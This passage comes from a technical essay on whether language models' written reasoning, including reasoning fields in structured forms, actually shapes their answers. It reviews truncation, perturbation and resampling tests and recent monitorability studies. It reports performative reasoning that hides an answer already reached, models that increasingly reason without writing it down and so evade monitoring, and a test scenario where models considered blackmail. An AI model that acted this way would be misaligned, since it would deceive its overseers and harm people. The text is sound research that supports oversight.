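This explanation is plausible but remains conjecture, because nobody seems to have trained otherwise identical models with and without a reward for correct format and compared how much their answers depended on the fields. Reinforcement learning might also have the opposite effect. Cox and colleagues speculate that steering failed on GPT-OSS 20B because this kind of training had made its answers depend more on what it wrote.

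Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Afterwards, the chain of thought was more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded, so ordinary training had left room for improvement.

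Their reward uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It does not measure whether one influences the other. Suppose a model recommends each of two routes half the time, and its justification always names the route it is about to recommend. Anyone who reads the justification can predict the recommendation perfectly, so the mutual information is one bit, the maximum. It would still be one bit if the model had chosen the route first and written the justification to match. Such a reward can make reasoning more useful to a reader without making the answer depend on it, so the separate finding about relevance matters more here.

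### Stronger models need less written reasoning

A weak model may need to write out an intermediate result that a stronger one can work out internally. The route form requires six multiplications and a comparison, so a capable model could plausibly find the best route without writing the totals.

Recent tests suggest that models may need written reasoning less than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. One finding, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026),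 is that a recent model solved much harder mathematics problems without written working than earlier models could.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. A base model has finished its initial training on large amounts of text, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts new text. draganover (2026) gathered further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to work without written reasoning in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Developers try to lower perplexity to make models more capable, so models are likely to keep getting better at reasoning without writing it out.

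None of this shows that models ignore the fields in a form. A person who can do sums in their head may still write them down and rely on the written figures. But newer models can do some reasoning without writing it down, so they may not need a field that an older model needed. Wang and colleagues describe the ability to reason without a chain of thought as an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model.

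### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

If required formats disrupt reasoning, they might also lead models to fill in fields without using them. Tam and colleagues started the debate over whether formats do this in 2024, when they compared free text with JSON and other formats on models of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of a set of school maths problems in free text, 75% when asked only for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also prescribed a schema. Almost all its JSON was readable, so formatting errors didn't cause the drop. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, strict formats often did as well as free text or better, possibly because they limited the choice of answers.

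Even in the original study, the loss wasn't universal. With OpenAI's schema-enforcing service, GPT-4o mini scored 92% on the maths problems, compared with 95% in free text, but it did slightly better with the schema at joining last letters. Critics, including the software company dottxt, objected that the comparisons were unfair because the prompts for free text and structured output differed in other ways.

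Later work suggests that how much room a form leaves for reasoning matters more than whether it uses JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on hard maths problems under different conditions.

| How the model had to answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Free chain of thought | 60% |
| Any valid JSON | 51% |
| JSON following a long schema in the prompt | 34% |
| Forced function call | 10% |

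The nine-point loss with plain JSON isn't statistically significant. *Capacity, Not Format* attributes the further loss under the long schema to redundant fields, so unused fields may also do harm. In a forced function call, the model has to return values for another program, and in practice it wrote only those values, with no reasoning. The drop to 10% is good evidence that this model needed to write out its reasoning on hard problems.

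The most thorough reassessment, *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), separates the format a prompt asks for from the masking that enforces it. Earlier comparisons had often changed both at once. It tested eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters. With the same prompt and expected format, masking left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names.

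The accompanying proof uses the masking formula to show that removing invalid options can't lower the probability of a valid correct answer. It doesn't cover how the format affects the reasoning, because it holds the reasoning fixed. Reasoning inside a JSON field was sometimes still worse than reasoning in free text. Qwen3.5-9B joined the last letters correctly 77% of the time when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 92% when it reasoned freely and a second model put the answer into JSON. Its accuracy inside the field varied very widely between prompts. The older Qwen3-8B did better inside the field, at 78% compared with 74% for free reasoning. *Constrained Decoding* attributes such gaps to differences in the prompts and formats, not to masking.

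*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema, using four models that took customers' orders. Enforcement changed the share of orders with the right meaning by between −1.7 and +4.3 percentage points, and the only statistically significant change was in the smallest model, from 0 to 2%. There is therefore little reason to think that masking itself makes models fill in fields without using them. A layout that postpones the reasoning or leaves no space for it is a much more likely cause.

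### Required fields can also improve answers

A structured format sometimes makes a model reason more. In *The Format Tax* (2026), when olmo3.1-32b answered logic puzzles in free text, it made low-effort guesses without reasoning on 16% of them. A required reasoning field prevented this. Two other models, gpt-5.4-nano and grok-4.1-fast, gained between 4 and 13% on the same puzzles with structured formats. In free text, they tended to fill in a table of answers before working through the clues, and early mistakes spread. JSON made them reason in a separate field first. These results were exceptions, however, and most of olmo's apparent gains disappeared once the guesses were excluded.

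*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (August 2026) provides the strongest evidence that reasoning fields can affect a model's answers. Models sorted items into categories with invented names, so they had to use the definitions rather than guess from the names. When the definitions appeared only in the schema, adding a required reasoning field before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points wherever there was room to improve. In every case tested, this also beat putting the definitions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) without a reasoning field.

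The gain held for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its native reasoning on, while native reasoning alone did not produce a comparable improvement, so a reasoning field can still help a model that has already reasoned. This is one task with made-up labels, and the result might differ for a form that requires a judgement about two roads, but the effect is too large to dismiss.

An improvement of this size means that adding the field changed many answers, but it doesn't establish that the field's content changed them. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites earlier work in which longer reasoning steps improved accuracy even when they added no new information, so some of the benefit may come from writing more before answering. The field may also have prompted the models to consult definitions they would otherwise have overlooked. A model could gain from looking up a definition and copying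 it into the field, yet still give the same label if someone put a mistake into the copy.

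## What does cutting the reasoning short show?

A simple way to test whether a model needs a reasoning field is to remove some of the field's text and ask for the answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model could reach it without the missing text. Lanham and colleagues ran this truncation test on free-text reasoning in 2023, and it needs only small changes to work on structured outputs.

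### How to run the test

Lanham and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question, let it write out its reasoning, and split that reasoning into sentences. They then showed it the question again with no reasoning, with the first sentence, with the first two, and so on. Each time, they asked for the single most likely answer and checked whether it matched the answer the model gave after its full reasoning.

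For the route form, suppose the relief organisation asks for a longer justification and the model writes four sentences: "Route A is faster and has the better road. Gunmen attacked a convoy on it two weeks ago. The notes report no attacks on Route B. Safety carries half the weight, so Route B comes out ahead." The test then has four steps:

1. Keep the request and everything in the form before the justification.
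2. Cut the justification after a given sentence, starting with an empty field and ending with all four sentences.
3. Close the field and write the name of the next one, so that the model has to answer at once.
4. Let the model write its recommendation and compare it with the original, B.

With two sentences left, the model continues from this text:

```
{
  "route_a": {"time": 4, "safety": 2, "road_condition": 4, "total": 3.0},
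  "route_b": {"time": 2, "safety": 4, "road_condition": 3, "total": 3.2},
  "justification": "Route A is faster and has the better road. Gunmen attacked a convoy on it two weeks ago.",
  "recommendation": "
```

This version leaves the scores and totals in place, so it tests only what the justification adds to them. A tester can also empty a single field, such as Route B's safety score, or empty all the reasoning fields together. Emptying them all can reveal the effect of redundant reasons, which seem to have no effect when removed one at a time. If the schema requires a number, the tester has to change it to allow a null.

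Another variant replaces the text with dots. Lanham and colleagues used strings of dots of many lengths to test whether the extra space alone helped the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "..." because earlier work found that filler without repetition gave more reliable measurements.

If the model has native reasoning, the tester must cut that short too, because the model may already have chosen B there. This requires access to that reasoning and a way to make the model continue from half-finished text, which commercial services don't always provide. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) say they could not repeat Lanham and colleagues' work on Anthropic's own models, partly because it required inserting text during generation.

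### The area over the curve

Suppose the organisation runs the test on many requests, each with a four-sentence justification, and gets these results:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the original | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

Plotting the matches against the share of the reasoning kept gives a curve that rises from 0.70 to 1. Each sentence is a quarter of the way across. The area under each quarter is its width, 0.25, times the average of the heights at its two ends, so the whole area is:

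```
0.25 × (0.75 + 0.85 + 0.925 + 0.975) = 0.875
```

The full square has an area of 1, which leaves 0.125 over the curve. Lanham and colleagues calculated this area separately for each length of reasoning, then averaged the results, weighting each length by how often it occurred. If 60% of the justifications had four sentences and an area of 0.125, and the other 40% had five sentences and an area of 0.20, the weighted average would be 0.155.

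A value near 0 means the model nearly always gives its final answer even when most of the reasoning is missing. A high value means the answer often differs from the final one until late in the reasoning. What counts as high depends on the number of options. If there are two routes, a model that guesses until it reads the fourth sentence will match half the time, which gives a value of 0.44. With five routes, it will match a fifth of the time, which gives a value of 0.70.

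The area also does not show the shape of the curve. Suppose a model always recommends Route A when the justification is empty, and always recommends Route B once it has the first sentence. The matches are then 0, 100, 100, 100 and 100%, and the area over the curve is again 0.125. Here the first sentence determines the answer and the other three add nothing, whereas the table shows a gradual rise, so it is better to report the whole curve.

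The fourth and last sentence of the justification already names the winner, so a jump in matches when it is included may show only that the model can read its own conclusion. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model, too, almost always stated its answer in the final steps of its reasoning.

### The first results

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each.

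| Questions | Area over the curve | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
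| School science, harder (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| School science, easier (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer in under 10% of cases on the three science sets and in over 60% on the algebra problems. On algebra, the answer after shortened reasoning rarely matched the answer after full reasoning until the last two sentences, so the model seems to have been working it out as it wrote.

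The area was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. The logic questions have the second-largest area, although reasoning raised accuracy on them by only one point, and on text completion reasoning lowered accuracy. As with the ACH matrix, gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, so a developer can't conclude that a reasoning field has no effect on the answers just because it doesn't improve accuracy.

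High accuracy limits how many answers can change. On the easier school science questions, the model was wrong about 4% of the time both with and without reasoning. Even if those errors fell on different questions, about 92% of the answers would still match. The value of 0.02 confirms that the model did not need the reasoning to answer these questions.

### Larger models

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. To save computing power, they measured only the first point on the curve, how often a model gives the same answer with no reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They then gave the models sums of 2 to 16 numbers. The larger the model and the easier the sum, the more often the answer was the same without reasoning.

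"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning, and that people who need faithful reasoning might choose a less capable model. That may not help the relief organisation, because a weaker model might depend more on the score fields and still recommend the wrong road more often.

Bentham and colleagues repeated the size comparison on three families of open models and found a flaw in it. Some small models favoured a particular letter whatever the question, and this bias made their answers match with and without reasoning. To correct for it, they shuffled the options, asked again without reasoning, and measured how often the model chose the same letter. They divided the original match rate by this figure.

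For example, a model that always picks "A" matches 100% of the time and picks the same letter 100% of the time after shuffling, which gives a ratio of 1. A capable model might match 90% of the time on questions with four options. After shuffling, it still picks the correct option, which has the same letter only about 25% of the time, so the ratio is 3.6. The correction separates a model that can identify the correct option from one that is biased toward the letter A. A form that always lists Route A first would need the same check.

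After the correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the measure, up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues therefore cautioned against using the measure to assess faithfulness. Larger Llama 2 models still matched more often than smaller ones, so the trend wasn't an artefact of letter preferences. A safer interpretation of the trend is that better models can answer more questions without written reasoning.

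### Dots are no longer a neutral filler

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with dots. Accuracy didn't improve on any of the eight sets, and on two of them it fell slightly as the string of dots grew. They took this as evidence that the model benefited from the content of its reasoning, not only from the extra processing that more tokens allow.

Newer models can answer more accurately when meaningless text comes before the answer. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of competition maths problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when a string of counting numbers came first. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a larger gain, from 18% to 34%, for Gemini 3 Pro on three-step questions with 300 counting tokens.

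The kind of filler matters too. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that none of the fillers helped Qwen3-235B with arithmetic, but all of them helped it count variables. On multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals or colours reduced it almost to zero.

A tester who uses dots should therefore also run the test with an empty field. If the model switches to Route A when the justification is empty but returns to B with a long row of dots, its answer depended on the length of the field rather than the words in it. If it switches only with the dots, the dots probably confused it.

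### Tests on reasoning models

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the test to native reasoning in open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They cut the thinking off after each sentence, closed it and made the model start its answer immediately. The answer was a JSON field for multiple-choice questions and a tool name in a function call for tool selection.

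| Task | Examples in which the answer was the same at every cut |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 87 to 99% |
| Writing a search query | 54 to 88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50 to 68% |
| Maths problems with a numeric answer | 8 to 31% |

The route form looks most like tool selection because it also asks for a choice from a short list. The model might therefore settle on its recommendation before writing anything, though the tool requests may have been easier than choosing between two closely matched roads.

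A model can settle on a wrong answer early. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy was only 5%, but the answer never changed on 39% of the questions, so most of those unchanged answers must have been wrong. The model may have stuck with a guess that its reasoning failed to improve.

Even when the answer did change, it usually stopped changing well before the reasoning ended. Across the original tasks, roughly half of the reasoning came after the last change. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly estimates that the last 15 to 30% of a chain of thought has negligible influence on the answer in the tasks it covers.

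### Recall questions and hard science questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on large models. It studied DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from a cleaned-up version of MMLU, which relies mainly on recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps to answer.

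At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- **Forced answer:** They cut the thinking and made the model answer immediately. For R1, they closed the thinking and opened a JSON object with an "answer" field.
- **Activation probe:** They trained a small classifier to read the coming answer from the model's activations, which it combined across all the tokens so far.
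- **Text reader:** They gave the partial reasoning to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer the writer was heading for. It could reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet point to one.

If the probe and the forced answer identify the final answer much earlier in the reasoning than the reader does, the text presents the question as open when the model is already very likely to give a particular answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. To measure it, they calculated how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning, then took the difference between the reader's rate and that of each of the other two methods.

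| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, so they had little room to improve, while the reader was much less accurate at first but caught up. On the hard science questions, R1's final answer became easier to predict from its activations at almost exactly the same rate as from its text, as one would expect if the model was working out the answer as it wrote. For GPT-OSS, the gap between activations and text was smaller on the hard questions than on recall, but still far from zero.

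These figures compare rates of improvement, so one method can be ahead of another throughout even when the value is near zero. The instructions also told the reader to reply "N/A" when in doubt, which must have delayed some of its predictions. Neither point explains why the gap was so much wider on recall questions, because the same reader and instructions were used for both sets.

The experiment also gives some evidence that when a model appears to change its mind, for example by writing "wait" and correcting itself, it isn't just for show. If it were, these changes should be just as common when the model is sure of its answer. In R1's responses to recall questions, Boppana and colleagues found 0.020 changes of mind per step when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 0.045 in the other responses. The rates for GPT-OSS were 0.053 and 0.096.

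Boppana and colleagues describe such moments as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief, but a twofold difference doesn't support so strong a claim. They also found no reliable timing. The text sometimes changed course after the probe's prediction had shifted and sometimes before, depending on the model, the questions and the size of the window they examined. A change of course in a justification field is a modest sign that the model was uncertain about that request, but it doesn't show which sentence altered the recommendation.

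### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer may mean only that the model worked out the missing part again. If a tester deletes Route B's total, the model can recalculate 3.2 from the scores. If the tester deletes the scores too, the model can estimate them from the notes. The answer stays at B, even though the model might have relied on the written total when it was there.

Jia and Mu (2026) point out in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that asking for the answer in a separate turn, as Lanham and colleagues did, gives the model a chance to start again from the question. Cutting the reasoning short within one response, as in the route form, gives the model less opportunity to do this but can't stop it from filling in the missing reasoning internally.

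Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, take the objection further by pointing out that deleting a sentence from the page leaves the knowledge behind it in the model. They remove that knowledge too, by retraining the model slightly so that one step of its reasoning becomes less likely. They check that its answers to other questions stay largely the same, then ask the original question again without any written reasoning. If the answer changes, the model probably depended on what that step stated.

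They treat the result as a lower bound, because the retraining may miss the relevant knowledge or the model may have a second route to the same answer. The method also works better for facts a model learned in training than for facts in a request, because retraining can't make a model unlearn an attack it has just read about in the notes.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares the influence of the prompt on the answer with that of the reasoning, without deleting any text. It uses gradients, which measure how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes in the model's representation of each token. This can show that the model is using text it didn't need, but it requires access to the model's internals.

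The objection doesn't matter if the organisation only wants to save money by shortening the form, since it then only needs to know that the recommendation stays the same without the justification. Other reasons for keeping the field, such as letting a reviewer correct it, depend on whether the model uses what is written there.

Deleting sentences one at a time is especially prone to this problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) used this method on 16 frontier models, at a cost of one or two dollars per model and task. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the deletions affected the answer. But a model that needed its chain of reasoning as a whole would still score low if it could reconstruct each deleted sentence from its neighbours.

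### When the answer changes

Cutting the reasoning short may itself change the answer, because a model that normally finishes its reasoning may behave strangely when its text stops halfway and an answer field appears. Boppana and colleagues saw signs of this in smaller models trained to imitate R1. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, although the probe could still predict the final answer. A truncation test alone would have suggested that these models had not yet reached an answer.

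The simplest safeguard is to run the full justification through the same procedure. If the model recommends A even with all four sentences in place, the inserted field name is the cause. Cutting a form's justification may also be less disruptive than cutting native reasoning, because a justification of two complete sentences is ordinary there, though an empty one is more unusual.

Datta and colleagues found that answers often switched for a sentence or two and then switched back, about one to two times per multiple-choice question and three to six times per maths problem. They filtered out these temporary switches by accepting a new answer only once it had lasted several sentences.

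It also helps to record the answer's probability along with its letter. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, score a cut by how far it lowers the probability of the original answer. If emptying the justification lowers the probability of B from 0.95 to 0.60, the recommendation is still B but the score is 0.35. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the letter changes but the score is only 0.02.

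A more thorough reply is to have the model write everything after the cut, including the rest of its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls this resampling. For the route form, the tester would cut the justification just before the sentence about the gunmen and have the model write the rest of the field and the recommendation 100 times. The tester would then set aside the runs in which the attack comes up again and compare the remaining recommendations with those from runs that kept the sentence.

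Macar and colleagues gave models a scenario where they had to decide whether to blackmail someone, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on average, but sentences with similar meaning that the model had itself produced at that point sometimes stopped the blackmail entirely. Inserting unnatural text can therefore make a test miss a real influence, as well as detect a false one.

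Resampling also helps when the decisive sentence comes late. *Thought Anchors* (2025) explains that if a model always writes a necessary step near the end, forced answers will be poor at every earlier cut, whether or not the earlier sentences mattered. With resampling, the model can still reach that step. However, a hundred runs for every sentence takes a lot of compute with a large model.

Resampling doesn't help when a model can reconstruct the missing reasoning. Suppose one model follows whatever scores are in the form but can estimate missing ones from the notes, and another bases its recommendation only on the attack on Route A. When the tester empties every reasoning field, both recommend B. To tell them apart, the tester would have to put different scores in the form.

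## What does altering the reasoning show?

A model can often rebuild reasoning that a tester has deleted. A perturbation test instead changes the content of the field, which gives a model that follows the field a reason to change its answer. If the tester alters the justification in the route form to support Route A and the model still recommends Route B, the model may have ignored the justification, or it may have read it, recognised the mistake and corrected it.

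### Five ways to alter a justification

The justification in the truncation test had four sentences: "Route A is faster and has the better road. Gunmen attacked a convoy on it two weeks ago. The notes report no attacks on Route B. Safety carries half the weight, so Route B comes out ahead." A tester could alter it in any of these ways:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Planted factual error | "The notes report three attacks on Route B." |
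| Reversed inference | "Safety carries half the weight, so Route A comes out ahead." |
| Changed number | "Gunmen attacked a convoy on it five weeks ago." |
| Paraphrase | "A fortnight ago, gunmen attacked a convoy on that road." |
| Wholly misleading reasoning | "Route A is faster and has the better road. The army has cleared it of gunmen. The notes report three attacks on Route B. Safety carries half the weight." |

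The paraphrase is the control. It keeps the meaning of the reasoning, so the recommendation should stay at B. If the paraphrase changes the recommendation as often as the planted error does, the tester can't attribute the changes to the error's content.

The other edits aren't equally informative. An attack five weeks ago is still alarming, so a model that relies on that sentence could reasonably stay with B. The reversed inference names Route A as the winner, so a model that switches to A may only have copied the verdict. The misleading version avoids this problem because it ends before the verdict.

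The tester must also decide what follows the altered sentence. If the rest of the field stays as it was, the last sentence still names Route B. If the model rewrites the rest, it can correct the error. Forcing an answer immediately after the edit prevents a written correction but makes the model answer from unfinished reasoning. In all these versions the scores and totals still favour B, so a test of the justification alone has to remove them.

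### Planted mistakes and paraphrases in 2023

Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in the assistant's reasoning, using the same assistant and eight question sets as in their truncation test. Another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the assistant continued from there before answering. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The mistake changed 24% to 20%. The assistant then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, found that 6% wasn't among the options and chose 4.67%.

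They again measured the area over the curve, which is higher when the answer changes more often. It ranged from 0.07 on the easier school science questions to 0.52 on algebra. The order of the question sets was almost the same as under truncation, but the area was higher on all eight. This makes sense, because a mistake can pull the model towards a wrong answer, whereas missing text only leaves it with less help. But part of the difference may be chance, because the model wrote new text after each mistake and would sometimes have reached a different answer even without the mistake.

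The paraphrase test instead checked whether the exact wording of the reasoning carried hidden information that helped the assistant. A model that hadn't seen the question reworded the opening sentences, and the assistant continued from there. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every question set, which is evidence against hidden information. The paper doesn't report how often individual answers changed, so this result can't show how much of the effect of planted mistakes was due to chance.

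### Removing reasoning and replacing it

The small-model study by Cox and colleagues gives the clearest comparison between deleting reasoning and altering it. For each of 20 model-task pairs, they took 50 questions the model had answered correctly. In one condition, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small changes to the reasoning, such as adding a "not" or swapping a word, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows the range across the five models.

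| Task | Answers changed after removal | Answers changed after misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Logical deduction | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |
| Sports plausibility | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Social acceptability | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 pairs. Misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima, although written reasoning had barely improved accuracy on that task. The models usually abandoned the right answer when the reasoning contradicted it. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but that later text can easily change it.

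Suppose a model recommends Route B even when the justification field is empty, but switches to Route A when the field lists three attacks on Route B. The model didn't need the justification to recommend Route B, but a reviewer can still change the recommendation by correcting the field. The removal test therefore matters most to a developer who wants to shorten the form, and the replacement test to one who wants reviewers to be able to correct it.

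If a model switches its answer after its justification is replaced, that doesn't prove the original justification produced the original answer. Tutek and colleagues point out that a planted mistake may make a model follow the written text instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used. The model in the example may have chosen B from the notes and switched only when it read a sentence about attacks, which had played no part in its first choice.

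### Necessity and sufficiency

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combine two versions of the test into a True-Thinking Score for each step of a model's reasoning. They alter a step while leaving the earlier text intact, which shows whether the model needs that step. Then they alter the earlier text as well, which shows whether the original step is enough on its own to support the answer. Each time they cut the reasoning after the step, force an answer and record the probability P of the model's original answer:

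```
necessity   = P(earlier text intact, step intact)
              − P(earlier text intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(earlier text altered, step intact)
              − P(earlier text altered, step altered)

score       = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)
```

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, because a step that pushes the model away from its answer affects it just as much as one that pushes it towards its answer. The researchers alter a sentence by adding a random nonzero whole number between −3 and 3 to each number in it. If the sentence has no numbers, they delete it.

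Suppose the justification includes the sentence "Route B scores 4 for safety and Route A scores 2." The tester changes it to "Route B scores 1 for safety and Route A scores 4", and makes similar changes to the score fields above it. The model gives these probabilities for B:

| | Sentence intact | Sentence altered |
|---|---|---|
| Score fields intact | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Score fields altered | 0.60 | 0.30 |

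Necessity is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10, and sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The score is their average, 0.20. The sentence repeats the score fields, so altering it makes little difference while they are intact. When the fields are wrong, only the sentence contains the original scores, and altering it makes three times as much difference. A test that altered only the sentence would have missed most of its influence.

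The 2026 revision of the paper applies the score to eight recent open models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering a step changed the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point, averaged over the two conditions. The share was over 30% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Nemotron3-Super-120B had the highest average score, but nearly 30% of its steps also scored 0.005 or less. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks of earlier work. Altering one check that Nemotron3-Nano wrote changed the probability of its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

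Zhao and colleagues then deleted steps in order of their scores and gave the shortened reasoning back to the model. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy after losing the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps first. Deleting many steps together is a useful check for redundant ones, but the remaining half may still contain the result, in which case the model only had to copy it.

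They also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 examples of its own shortened reasoning. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while the average length fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper gives the reduction as 66%, but that is roughly the share that remained.

A step can score low even if the answer depends on it. Forced answers are often poor early in a long solution, so even an essential early step can score close to zero. Later steps did tend to score higher, as expected if this happens often. A step may also score low because a small change to a number is irrelevant, as with the attack five weeks ago, or so obviously wrong that the model corrects it.

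Evidence from the models' activations partly addresses these doubts. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations of high-scoring and low-scoring steps to find a direction separating them, much as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no". Then, in cases where a model had answered correctly despite an altered step, they pushed that step's activations in the high-scoring direction. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this changed up to 55% of the correct answers on one set of competition problems to wrong ones, compared with 4% for a random push. In a Llama model, the figures were 18% and 4%. These figures are for each model's most responsive layer, but they suggest that the score reflects a real difference in whether the model uses a step.

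### When the model notices the mistake

Suppose a tester plants the sentence about three attacks on Route B and lets the model finish the form. Jia and Mu distinguish three responses, which might look like this:

| Response | How the model finishes the justification | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | "Safety carries half the weight, so Route B comes out ahead." | B |
| Self-correction | "In fact, the notes report no attacks on Route B, so it comes out ahead." | B |
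| Propagation | "Safety carries half the weight, so Route A comes out ahead." | A |

Only propagation changes the recommendation. A tester who records only whether the recommendation changed can't tell bypass from self-correction, and will report that the model ignored its reasoning in both cases. That report is wrong for self-correction, because the model must have read the sentence and compared it with the notes to correct it. Most organisations would want a model to do this when it finds a false statement in its own form.

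A result in *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) depends on this distinction. An agent based on GPT-4o answered questions on general knowledge, science and mathematics. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first step of its reasoning, had the agent write the later steps again, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate how similar the new answer was to the original. If the reversal was strong enough and the answer was still nearly identical, the case counted as a violation of faithfulness. The violation rate was 77%, and Khanzadeh calls the written reasoning "Reasoning Theater".

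In one case, Khanzadeh made the agent start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change. Its final answer barely changed, with a similarity of 0.97 to the original. That could mean that the reasoning didn't affect the answer, or that the agent knew the premise was false and rejected it. Khanzadeh's reading of the altered reasoning supports the second explanation in many cases, because the agent "often identifies the contradiction" in later steps and returns to its original view. Khanzadeh counts these cases as failures of faithfulness and doesn't separate them from cases in which the agent didn't address the contradiction.

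The sample is also small. The paper describes a setup with 500 questions, but the 77% comes from 23 violations in 30 pieces of reasoning, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The paper also gives rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. These can't all come from the same 30 cases, since the three rates would need at least 40 between them, and it isn't clear how many questions they are based on.

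A much larger experiment suggests that self-correction is common enough to undermine this kind of test. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They used only problems that every model had solved. At five points in each model's reasoning, they made one of seven changes:

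- a correct step by another model
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far
- random characters scattered through a step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of reasoning about an unrelated topic

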